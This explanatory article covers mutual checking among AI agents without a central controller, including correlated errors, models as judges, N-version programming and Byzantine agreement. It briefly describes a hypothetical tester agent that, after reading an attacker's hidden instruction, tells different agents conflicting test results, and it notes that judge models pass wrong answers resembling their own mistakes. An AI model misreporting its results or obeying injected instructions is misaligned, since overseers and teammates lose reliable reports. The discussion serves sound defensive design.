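# Mutual checking among AI agents without a central controller

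## What it means for AI agents to check each other

In mutual checking, several AI agents share a task and examine one another's output, so that one can catch an error that another has missed. In a decentralised system, no member of the group manages the rest. Mutual checking has become a practical concern because organisations now use AI agents in groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how these groups form when separate departments automate their own work and the results then have to fit together. For instance, an agent that processes new employees has to deal with agents that set up computer accounts and pay.

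### Agents and the ways to connect them

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and memory to pursue a task. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and produce code. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools it may use, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. At each turn the agent reads its history, picks an action such as searching the web or running code, receives the result, and adds both to the history. When the history becomes too long for the model to read at once, part of it drops out. An agent can check a claim only against its history and what its tools return, and two agents on the same task rarely have the same history.

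Anyone who builds a team of agents has to choose its topology, meaning which agents can message which, and who makes the decisions. Some teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work among the others, collects their results and can overrule them. Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements.

An independent team has no manager, but its agents exchange nothing, so they can't check each other's work. Each agent sends its output to a collecting step, which in the version Kim and colleagues tested joins the outputs without comparing them.

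In a centralised team, the agents report to an orchestrator and never to each other. The orchestrator decides how to combine their results, whether to override an agent, and when the work is finished.

In a decentralised team, any agent can message any other, and the agents decide the result among themselves. In this study, they do so through rounds of debate aimed at consensus. In a hybrid team, the orchestrator still makes the final decision, but some agents can also message each other directly.

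The number of channels grows quickly when every agent can reach every other. Four peers have six channels between them and ten have 45, whereas an orchestrator with ten subordinates needs only ten. Kim and colleagues measured all four arrangements and found that which one does best depends heavily on the task.

### A release team with no manager

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download old invoices, and four agents handle the change. The author writes the code, the tester runs it, and the security reviewer reads it for weaknesses an attacker could use. The release agent installs the new version on the shop's live servers and can restore the old one. The four write to each other directly and none can overrule the rest, but they follow a fixed rule that the release agent installs nothing until both the tester and the security reviewer have approved.

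The team is invented but realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a program in which an architect, a coder, a tester and a reviewer pass work along in a fixed order until the reviewer approves it. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a study of automated code review, each agent covers one aspect of quality, such as security, and decides for itself whether to pass control to another agent or issue the final review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing human approval for the great majority of changes with sign-off by agents, backed by test results and security scans.

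Each member of the release team works from different material.

| Agent | What it can see | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The request, the existing code, its own earlier reasoning | Its own misreading of the request |
| Tester | The program running on a test computer, the list of required behaviour | Cases that no test covers; differences between the test computer and the live ones |
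| Security reviewer | The changed code, a catalogue of known weaknesses | Dangers in code that the change did not touch; whether the feature is any use to customers |
| Release agent | The two approvals, the state of the live computers | Anything that the approvals leave out |

A blind spot is a kind of error that an agent regularly fails to notice. Some blind spots come from the agent's position, as in the table. Others come from the underlying model, and four agents that run on the same model may well share those. The team also has boundaries, where one agent's work, information or authority ends and another's begins. When the tester sends the release agent only the word "passed", the work crosses a boundary, but the release agent doesn't receive anything else the tester observed.

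Suppose the author's code puts the invoice number in the web address and never checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it. Anyone who changes the number can read someone else's invoice. The tester logs in as a customer, downloads that customer's own invoices and reports that everything works, so the author has no reason to look again.

To stop this error, an agent, most likely the security reviewer, has to notice it. "Notice" here means only that the agent's output identifies the problem. The reviewer then has to report the flaw to an agent that can act on it, but it might instead rank the flaw as minor and leave it out of a short approval. Finally, the agent that receives the warning has to act on it. The author may instead reply, falsely but plausibly, that the login code already handles ownership, and the reviewer may withdraw the objection. Coverage, the share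 of possible errors that at least one agent would catch and act on, depends on all three steps. If the reviewer notices 90% of such flaws, reports 90% of those it notices, and the others act on 90% of its reports, the team stops about 73% of the flaws.

Nobody can list every possible error, so engineers can't measure coverage exactly, but they can estimate it by planting known faults and counting how many the team stops. The testing checklist in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes planted faults such as crashes, invented facts and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read).

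There is some evidence that failures to correct errors distinguish bad debates among agents from good ones better than faulty reasoning does. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in which groups of agents debated questions from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Of the 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and still ended in a wrong answer, 94.9 percent included a failure to recover from or correct an error. A wrong final answer almost always implies an uncorrected error, so their comparison with 500 debates that ended well is more informative. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35 percent of both the good and the bad debates, but failures of correction appeared in 37 percent of the good debates and 94 percent of the bad ones. A minority of agents who began with the right answer changed the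 group's final answer in 5.8 percent of debates and failed to do so in 13.5 percent.

In these debates, the group often failed to adopt a correct answer that an agent had proposed. It is uncertain how far this applies to a release team. The agents ran on open models much weaker than the strongest of 2026, and they mostly argued over answers, while a tester can run the program and point to the result. Pitre and colleagues note that their debates do not fully represent software-development agents.

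### Withstanding a fault and recovering from one

Checks before a release support robustness, the ability to keep working despite faults, while repairs afterward support resilience, the ability to recover from them. The release team is robust if the reviewer blocks the invoice code after the tester wrongly approves it. It is resilient if, when the flawed version reaches customers, the release agent promptly restores the old one, the author fixes the code, and the tester adds a test that would have caught the flaw.

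Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measure robustness and resilience separately in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They score robustness as a team's average reward while a disturbance continues, and resilience as its average reward from the damaged state onwards, with no further disturbance. They give the example of a city's power grid, which needs robustness to hold steady through noisy sensors and small swings in demand, and resilience to restore supply after an earthquake. A team can have either without the other. Some of their agents coped well with constant noise but failed when they started from an unusual state, often because they had met few such states in training. Robustness also depended on the kind of fault. A team that tolerated small errors in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent received false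 observations. These agents learned by trial and error to control robots, traffic and power networks, and were not language models, so the results are only a warning for the release team.

Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (2026), draw much the same distinction for teams of language-model agents, but *Resilience* (2026) treats the capacity to withstand shocks as one half of resilience. The narrower sense of resilience is more useful for judging a team, because recovery cannot make up for every failure of robustness. The release agent can restore the old version of the shop within a minute, but that doesn't undo the exposure of invoices that strangers have already read.

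### Where the idea comes from

The idea of getting reliable results from unreliable parts long predates AI agents. Von Neumann (1952) treated error as an essential part of a machine's design in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. His basic method was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the majority result. This works only if the machines err independently. The part that takes the majority can also fail, and if it fails more than about one time in six, the results of repeated voting drift towards pure chance.

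Von Neumann also noticed that if a machine's answer leaves through a single last component, the machine can be no more reliable than that component. The release agent is in this position, because installing the wrong file would undo the careful work of the other three agents. Von Neumann removed this limit by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires and accepting a signal only when nearly all the wires in the bundle agreed. He calculated that for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run eight hours between errors, using components that failed once in 200 operations, the designer would have to duplicate everything about 14,000 times.

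Von Neumann's components failed at random, but aircraft raised a harder problem. In *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, Lamport recalls that the oil embargo of the 1970s created interest in aeroplanes that save fuel by being aerodynamically unstable. Only a computer can fly such a plane, and he says the wings fall off if the computer stops for 20 milliseconds. Several computers can vote on what to do, but a broken sensor may send different values to different computers, so that even the working ones disagree. In 1982, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, presented this as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. The generals have to agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them tell different things to different colleagues. With ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals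 are loyal.

A Byzantine agent is one that may send wrong or inconsistent messages, because it is faulty or malicious, and that nobody can identify in advance. The two causes call for different defences, because a faulty agent's errors fall more or less anywhere, while an attacker will place them where the checks are weakest. Lamport and colleagues show the difference with signatures that prove who sent a message. Simple arithmetic is enough to protect the signatures against random malfunction, because a broken processor would produce a valid one only by luck. Protecting them against what the paper calls a malicious intelligence requires cryptography. In the release team, a tester is faulty if its test computer has run out of disk space and it reports success for tests that never ran. A tester that has read an attacker's hidden instruction may tell the release agent that the tests passed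 and the author that they are still running. That tester is malicious in its effect, whatever one thinks about the intentions of a language model.

The older theory only partly fits agent teams. Von Neumann's machines and the computers on an aircraft all do the same job on the same input, so healthy ones should agree and a vote makes sense. The members of the release team do different jobs. If only the security reviewer can recognise the invoice flaw, a majority vote would approve the release by three to one.

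### The case for a team without a centre, and the doubt

An orchestrator is a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues point out that its weaknesses become bottlenecks for the entire system. If it divides the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the work of every agent downstream suffers, and those agents generally cannot see enough of the task to object. A team of equals does not depend on one agent in this way. It can also consider more viewpoints, since a reviewer can challenge an author directly without first convincing an orchestrator that the point deserves attention.

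The doubt about mutual checking is that no agent sees all of the work. A single agent keeps everything it has done in one memory. According to Kim and colleagues, a team has to compress the overall picture into messages, which loses information. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe do not necessarily form a safe group. Suppose the tester approves the invoice code on Monday. On Tuesday the reviewer finds the ownership flaw, and the author's repair breaks the download button. The reviewer looks only at security, so it approves the repair. With two approvals, the release agent installs the new version. Each approval was correct for the version that the agent examined, but the tester never ran the version that customers received. An orchestrator might have missed this too, since it also works largely from summaries, but it would at least have been responsible for comparing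 the two versions.

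## How much protection several checkers give

Suppose the online shop adds two more security reviewers to the release team to catch flaws like the one in its invoice code. The release agent now installs nothing if any of the three objects, so a flaw reaches customers only if all three miss it. Say each reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, so that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the odds for the others, two reviewers will both miss one flaw in 100 and all three will miss one in 1,000. In general, if each of k checkers independently misses an error with probability p, they all miss it with probability pᵏ.

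Several real checkers rarely catch as many flaws as they would if their misses were independent. A flaw that gets past one competent checker is usually subtle, so the next checker is more likely than usual to miss it too.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how much the extra versions help when some inputs are harder than others. They defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For an agent that checks work, x can be a particular error and θ(x) the probability that a checker of a given kind misses it.

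Take two such checkers and one error. Both miss it with probability θ(x)². To find how often they both miss an error in general, average this over all the errors the team will meet, giving common errors more weight than rare ones. With E for that average, the joint miss rate is E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

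(E[θ])² is the rate that independence predicts, and the variance is added to it. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently only in that case. Keeping the programmers apart doesn't change this, because they will still struggle with the same hard inputs.

The example of the three reviewers shows how much the variance can matter. Suppose that 80% of flaws are easy and each reviewer misses only 1% of those, while 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 46% of them. Each reviewer still misses 10% of all flaws, since 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.1. But all three miss the same flaw in 0.8 × 0.01³ + 0.2 × 0.46³ ≈ 0.0195 of cases, or about one flaw in 51.

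| Reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if misses are independent | Flaws that all miss, if 20% of flaws are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 24 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 51 |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,150 |

Nearly all the joint misses are hard flaws, and each extra reviewer cuts those only by about half. The shop would need seven reviewers to get the protection that the simple formula predicts for three. It couldn't detect the problem from the reviewers' separate records, because each reviewer misses 10% in both columns. In the extreme case, a checker always gives the same verdict on the same material, so θ(x) is 0 or 1 for every error. A second copy then misses exactly what the original missed, and adding copies doesn't catch any more errors.

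Hard errors also make an approval weaker evidence that a change is sound. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious flaw and the reviewers never object to a sound change. If reviewers missed flaws independently, a change with three approvals would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being flawed. With the mix of easy and hard flaws, the chance is about 1 in 460. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for people who oversee AI systems, warns that a shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement, because every agent reaches the same conclusion and none flags a problem.

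### Covering each other's blind spots

The variance formula assumes that all the checkers are of one kind. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and an error that is hard for checker A may be easy for checker B. The rate at which both miss an error becomes

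E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Two checkers cover each other's blind spots exactly when the covariance is negative, and in that case they do better than independent checkers.

For example, suppose half of the shop's flaws are coding errors and half are wrong settings on the live servers. Checker A reads code and misses 1% of the coding errors and 19% of the wrong settings. Checker B inspects the servers and misses 19% of the coding errors and 1% of the wrong settings. Each misses 10% of flaws overall, but they both miss the same flaw only once in 526, compared with once in 100 if their misses were independent. This pair lets through about a tenth as many flaws as the three similar reviewers did.

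So the most accurate checker isn't always the best one to add. In the example with hard flaws, adding a second copy of the reviewer cuts the joint miss rate from 10% to 4.2%. Adding a much weaker checker, which misses 25% of all flaws but finds hard ones as often as easy ones, would cut it to 2.5%.

The formula also describes a builder and its checker. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses one θ for the probability that the builder produces a flaw in a given situation, and the other for the probability that the checker then misses it. Ghanem expects a larger positive covariance if both agents run on the same model, because a model that tends to write a faulty pattern also tends to judge that pattern unlikely to be wrong, and so not flag it. This is plausible, but Ghanem labels it a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it directly across agents that build, defend and test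 software.

### Programs that people and agents wrote separately

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, without contacting each other. After each version passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

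Some supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that they had examined only whether versions fail independently of each other. Versions can fail together more often than independence would predict and still be worth combining. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar conclusion in their review of the research, *Modelling software design diversity*. They found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement about how much more.

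In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs. Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when only 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

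Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses them, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems that Ron and colleagues could compare, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

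Voting still helped. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide each case. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%.

Those averages make the vote look a little better than it was. One program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without it, the other 47 programs average about 173 failures. A vote easily removes such a program's failures because the other two programs outvote it, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. In each of the three languages, 419 is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together.

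Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Average reliability, the share of solutions that passed every test, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were 43% and 44% of those expected with independent failures, so going from three programs to five made little difference.

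Combining different models worked much better than running one model repeatedly. Three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the possible gain, while three from a mix of models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made very little difference. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The best pairing scored 0.97.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. Some programs that failed different tests had the same underlying fault. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on the same bad shortcut. A team may therefore overestimate its agents' diversity if it judges by whether their failures look different. The overlap was also worse on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a second opinion would be most useful.

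Agents did not review each other's programs in either of these experiments. The results apply to reviewing only if an agent that would make a mistake is also less likely to notice it in another agent's work. The evidence on language models as judges suggests this is often true.

### How alike the mistakes of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

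Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because good exam questions include tempting wrong options, and even models with nothing in common would often choose the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a different distortion, that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81% of questions. The paper's measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the remainder by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

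They used this score to study nine models as judges. Each judge marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw the same effect and explain that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake itself.

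Both groups also report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this holds generally, mutual checking loses some of its value as models improve. But Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in their programs. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, because the weak ones kept making the same simple mistakes. Differences in what was measured may explain part of the conflict. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and a strong model may choose only the most plausible of them, while a program can go wrong in many more ways. It is too early to say which trend will dominate for agents that do long tasks.

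Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three models were well behind the best of late 2026. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. For three equally accurate forecasters with that correlation, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of such forecasters would be equivalent to no more than 1.3 independent ones.

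The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answer 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because the same unforeseen outcome determines both. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. A better sign of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen.

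### What a vote among models adds

The release team lets any reviewer block a change, which catches the most errors but also raises the most false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, independently of the others, the team will block 14% of them. A majority vote would raise fewer false alarms, but it would let a flaw through whenever at least two of the three reviewers miss it. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of flaws, a vote would miss 2.8%. With the earlier mix of easy and hard flaws, it would miss 8.8%, hardly better than one reviewer.

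On the hardest errors, a majority vote is less reliable than a single checker. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, if each checker has a 60% chance of being wrong about a case, a vote of three will be wrong 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

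Majority voting helps someone who doesn't already know which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. The average model in their study scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Correlated errors still made the vote much less accurate than it would have been with independent voters. Fifteen independent voters, each 75% accurate, would reach a correct majority on roughly 98% of the questions.

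At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole knows the answer. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on about 98.7% of questions. A right answer is also of little use unless someone can recognise it.

Even a large group of models may not contain one that gets a given problem right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models tried the same 330 mathematics problems and all failed on the same 17, or about 5%. Any system that chooses among the models' answers must fail on those problems too. The number of such shared failures was also hard to predict from smaller groups. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models fail together, underestimated the failures of the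 whole group by a factor of 2.5, and by a factor of about eight on a set of harder problems.

Some of these universal failures may be due to faulty questions. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, Manrique and colleagues found one with contradictory wording and two that referred to a document the models hadn't received. The mathematics study had only 17 failures, so a few faulty questions would change its result noticeably.

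Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit on what voting can achieve. They imagine that each model receives a hidden score on every true-or-false question and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models and reflects how hard the question is, while the remainder is each model's own luck. As the group grows, the luck averages out, but the common part doesn't. If each model has an error rate ε and any two scores have a correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited group approaches

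Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 3.5%. More models of the same kind can't bring it any lower.

Turkmen and colleagues also propose a way to choose the group. They add one model at a time, picking whichever contributes the most information about the right answer beyond what the group already provides. They do this because models' errors aren't independent; if they were, the most accurate models would be the best choice. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, this method beat choosing by accuracy at the same cost. It requires a set of questions with known answers, which a team that does open-ended work may not have.

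### Choosing checkers that differ

Given the results of Nogueira and colleagues, using a different model as the checker is the obvious first step. The evidence that models from different companies are independent is poor, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues estimated that sharing a developer raises the rate at which two models agree on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points in the set of 71 models, where the average was 60%, and by about 7 points in the larger set, where the average was 42%. Most of the agreement therefore remains when the developers differ. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

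Ghanem lists what two agents can have in common, and changing vendors affects only some of it. Competing companies train their models on much of the same public text and code, and one company may build its product on another's model. The two agents may also run in the same software, with the same instructions and search tools, and check the work against the same faulty description of what the customer wanted.

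A team can instead compare how its candidate models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this without questions that have known answers. They collected the replies of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies of two models together, as one would compress a computer file. If the combined file is hardly larger than the file for one reply alone, the two replies share a lot of their structure. After a correction for how often each character occurs, this measure helped predict which models would fail together on ten unrelated tests.

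The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar ones. Comparing the meaning of the replies showed no such pattern. The overall association was weak (−0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, after allowing for accuracy and meaning), so the method is better for shortlisting checkers than for proving that two of them are independent. Tieman and Markou tested plain models, not agents with tools and memories.

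Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the prompts as well did very little for their programs, although this is the usual advice and Gradient Institute suggests it. Telling one copy of a model to be an unconventional programmer doesn't give it knowledge that the other copies lack. A role such as "security reviewer" may still help direct an agent's attention, but it's no reason to expect the agent's mistakes to be independent of the others'.

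Giving checkers different information probably helps more, although none of these studies tested this directly. If the shop's reviewer reads only the author's account of the invoice feature, it will inherit any misunderstanding in that account, whatever model it runs on. A reviewer that starts from the customer's original request could notice the misunderstanding. Even an original document can mislead everyone who reads it. Ron and colleagues traced some failures in their experiment to an ambiguous passage in the specification. Checkers should also reach their verdicts before seeing each other's, since agents often change their answers after hearing from others.

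The largest differences are likely to come from tools and methods. An agent that runs the program and one that reads its code can miss different things even if they use the same model. A program that searches code for known faults by fixed rules doesn't share a language model's tendencies, but it finds only the faults its rules cover. For the invoice flaw, the shop might have one agent read the code and another log in as one customer and try to download a second customer's invoice.

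Checkers can also become less diverse over time. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, point out that testing and repair make each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. This could also happen to a team that gives all its agents the same list of lessons after every incident. Each agent would get better at finding flaws like the earlier ones, but they would all miss the flaws that remain.

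The shop can use known flaws to test whether its reviewer is independent of its author. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the reviewer misses the author's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the author's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer protects much less against this author's flaws than its general record suggests. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence, and a ratio below 1 would mean the reviewer is especially good at finding this author's flaws.

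A few hundred flaws are enough to show a difference that large, but confirming a very low joint miss rate takes many more. To be 95% confident that fewer than one flaw in 1,000 gets past all three reviewers, the shop would have to plant about 3,000 realistic flaws and see the team catch every one.

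## How agents filter bad answers without a leader

A team whose checkers have different blind spots still needs a way to handle their disagreements. Suppose the tester reports that the invoice download is safe and the security reviewer reports that it isn't. An orchestrator could decide between them. Without one, each agent has to decide how much weight to give messages from the others, some of which may be faulty or under an attacker's control.

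### Agreement when some members lie

The theory of Byzantine agreement deals with the narrower problem of how honest participants can act on the same information when others send them conflicting messages. Lamport and colleagues reduced it to one sender giving an order to everyone else, and set two conditions. All honest receivers must act on the same order, and if the sender is honest, that must be the order it sent.

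Three participants can't guarantee both conditions if one of them may lie. Suppose the tester reports to the release agent and the author, who then compare what they heard. The release agent hears "passed" from the tester, but the author says the tester told it "failed". Either the author is lying or the tester told them different things, and the release agent can't tell which because it sees the same messages in both cases. If the author is lying, the tester is honest and the release agent has to act on "passed". It therefore has to do the same when the tester is lying. By the same reasoning, the author then has to act on "failed", so two honest agents act on different reports.

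Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. The tester also reports to the security reviewer, and the three receivers tell each other what they heard and take the majority. If the tester is honest and one receiver lies, each of the other two has two true reports and one false one. If the tester lies, the three honest receivers all have the same three reports, so they reach the same verdict.

Because more than two-thirds of the members must be honest, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, so four members can tolerate one liar, seven can tolerate two and ten can tolerate three. This bound applies when a participant can misreport what another one told it. If every message carries an unforgeable signature, the author can't falsely claim that the tester reported "failed", and Lamport and colleagues showed that the honest participants can then agree no matter how many liars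 there are.

A signature proves that the tester wrote "passed", but not that the code works. Language models also phrase things differently each time. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the classical protocols agree on values that are identical to the last byte, which language models don't supply. If one agent writes "check the owner before the download" and another writes "verify that the customer owns the invoice", a program that counts identical messages would record a disagreement, even though the advice is the same.

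### Filtering with only local knowledge

Many classical protocols require every participant to hear from every other one, or to know how the network is laid out. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues studied a simpler method, in which an agent uses only the messages from its neighbours, the agents that can reach it directly. Each agent holds a number, such as a sensor reading, and assumes that at most F of its neighbours are misbehaving. In every round, it discards the F highest numbers above its own and the F lowest below, or all the numbers on a side that has fewer than F. It then replaces its number with a weighted average of that number and the ones that remain. Misbehaving agents can't pull an honest agent outside the range of the honest agents' numbers, because it would discard any number outside that range.

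The limit F applies to each neighbourhood, not to the whole network. A set S of misbehaving agents is F-local if no agent outside S has more than F neighbours in S. In symbols, |Nᵢ ∩ S| ≤ F for every agent i outside S, where Nᵢ is the set of i's neighbours. A large network can therefore contain many more than F bad agents if they are spread thinly enough.

The filter's drawback is that it can also discard honest disagreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to the rest of its own group and to two members of the other. Suppose F is 2, and one group starts at 10 and the other at 20. Every agent receives two numbers that differ from its own and discards both, so no agent ever changes its number, even though none is misbehaving.

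To avoid such a deadlock, at least one agent has to receive more outside messages than it can discard. A network is r-robust if, for every two non-empty groups S₁ and S₂ with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. In symbols, |Nᵢ \ Sₖ| ≥ r for some agent i in Sₖ, where Nᵢ is the set of agent i's neighbours and k is 1 or 2. If r is F + 1, that agent keeps at least one outside message after discarding F.

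In a network of seven agents that can all message one another, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members. Each of those members has at least four neighbours outside the group, so the network is 4-robust. It isn't 5-robust, because if the agents split three against four, no agent has more than four neighbours outside its own group. With r = F + 1, the largest possible F is 3. Since all seven agents are neighbours, a 3-local set here is a set of at most three bad agents.

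### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of filter to language models in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Written answers have no natural order, so an agent can't discard the highest and lowest. Instead, it scores every answer for correctness and discards only the lowest-scoring ones.

Each agent first answers the question alone, gives its answer a score between 0 and 1, and sends the answer to its neighbours. It then scores each answer it receives from them, following an instruction to solve the problem independently, evaluate the proposed answer and return a single number. It drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. It then reads the remaining answers in order of score and writes a new answer. For this step, it is instructed to prefer high-scoring answers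 but to keep its current one if it believes that one is correct. The agents repeat the process from the sending step for T rounds.

For example, say F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four of these are below 0.8, so the agent drops the lowest three and keeps the 0.7 and both 0.9s. If it had scored its own answer 0.2, it would have dropped only the 0.1.

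Each agent makes one model call for its first answer and two in each round, one to score the answers it received and one to revise its own, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls per question over T rounds. Lee and colleagues used seven agents and six rounds in most tests, which comes to 91 calls, whereas a plain vote on seven separate answers needs seven. Extra neighbours make each call longer but don't add calls.

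Under the classical bound, seven agents can tolerate two liars, but Lee and colleagues can allow for three (F = 3) because their protocol guarantees less than exact agreement. They show that in an (F + 1)-robust network, a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it scores below all the reliable agents' answers. They also show that the deletions can't split such a network into isolated parts, so at least one agent's information can always reach all the others. Neither property ensures that the agents finish with the same answer or that their answers are right.

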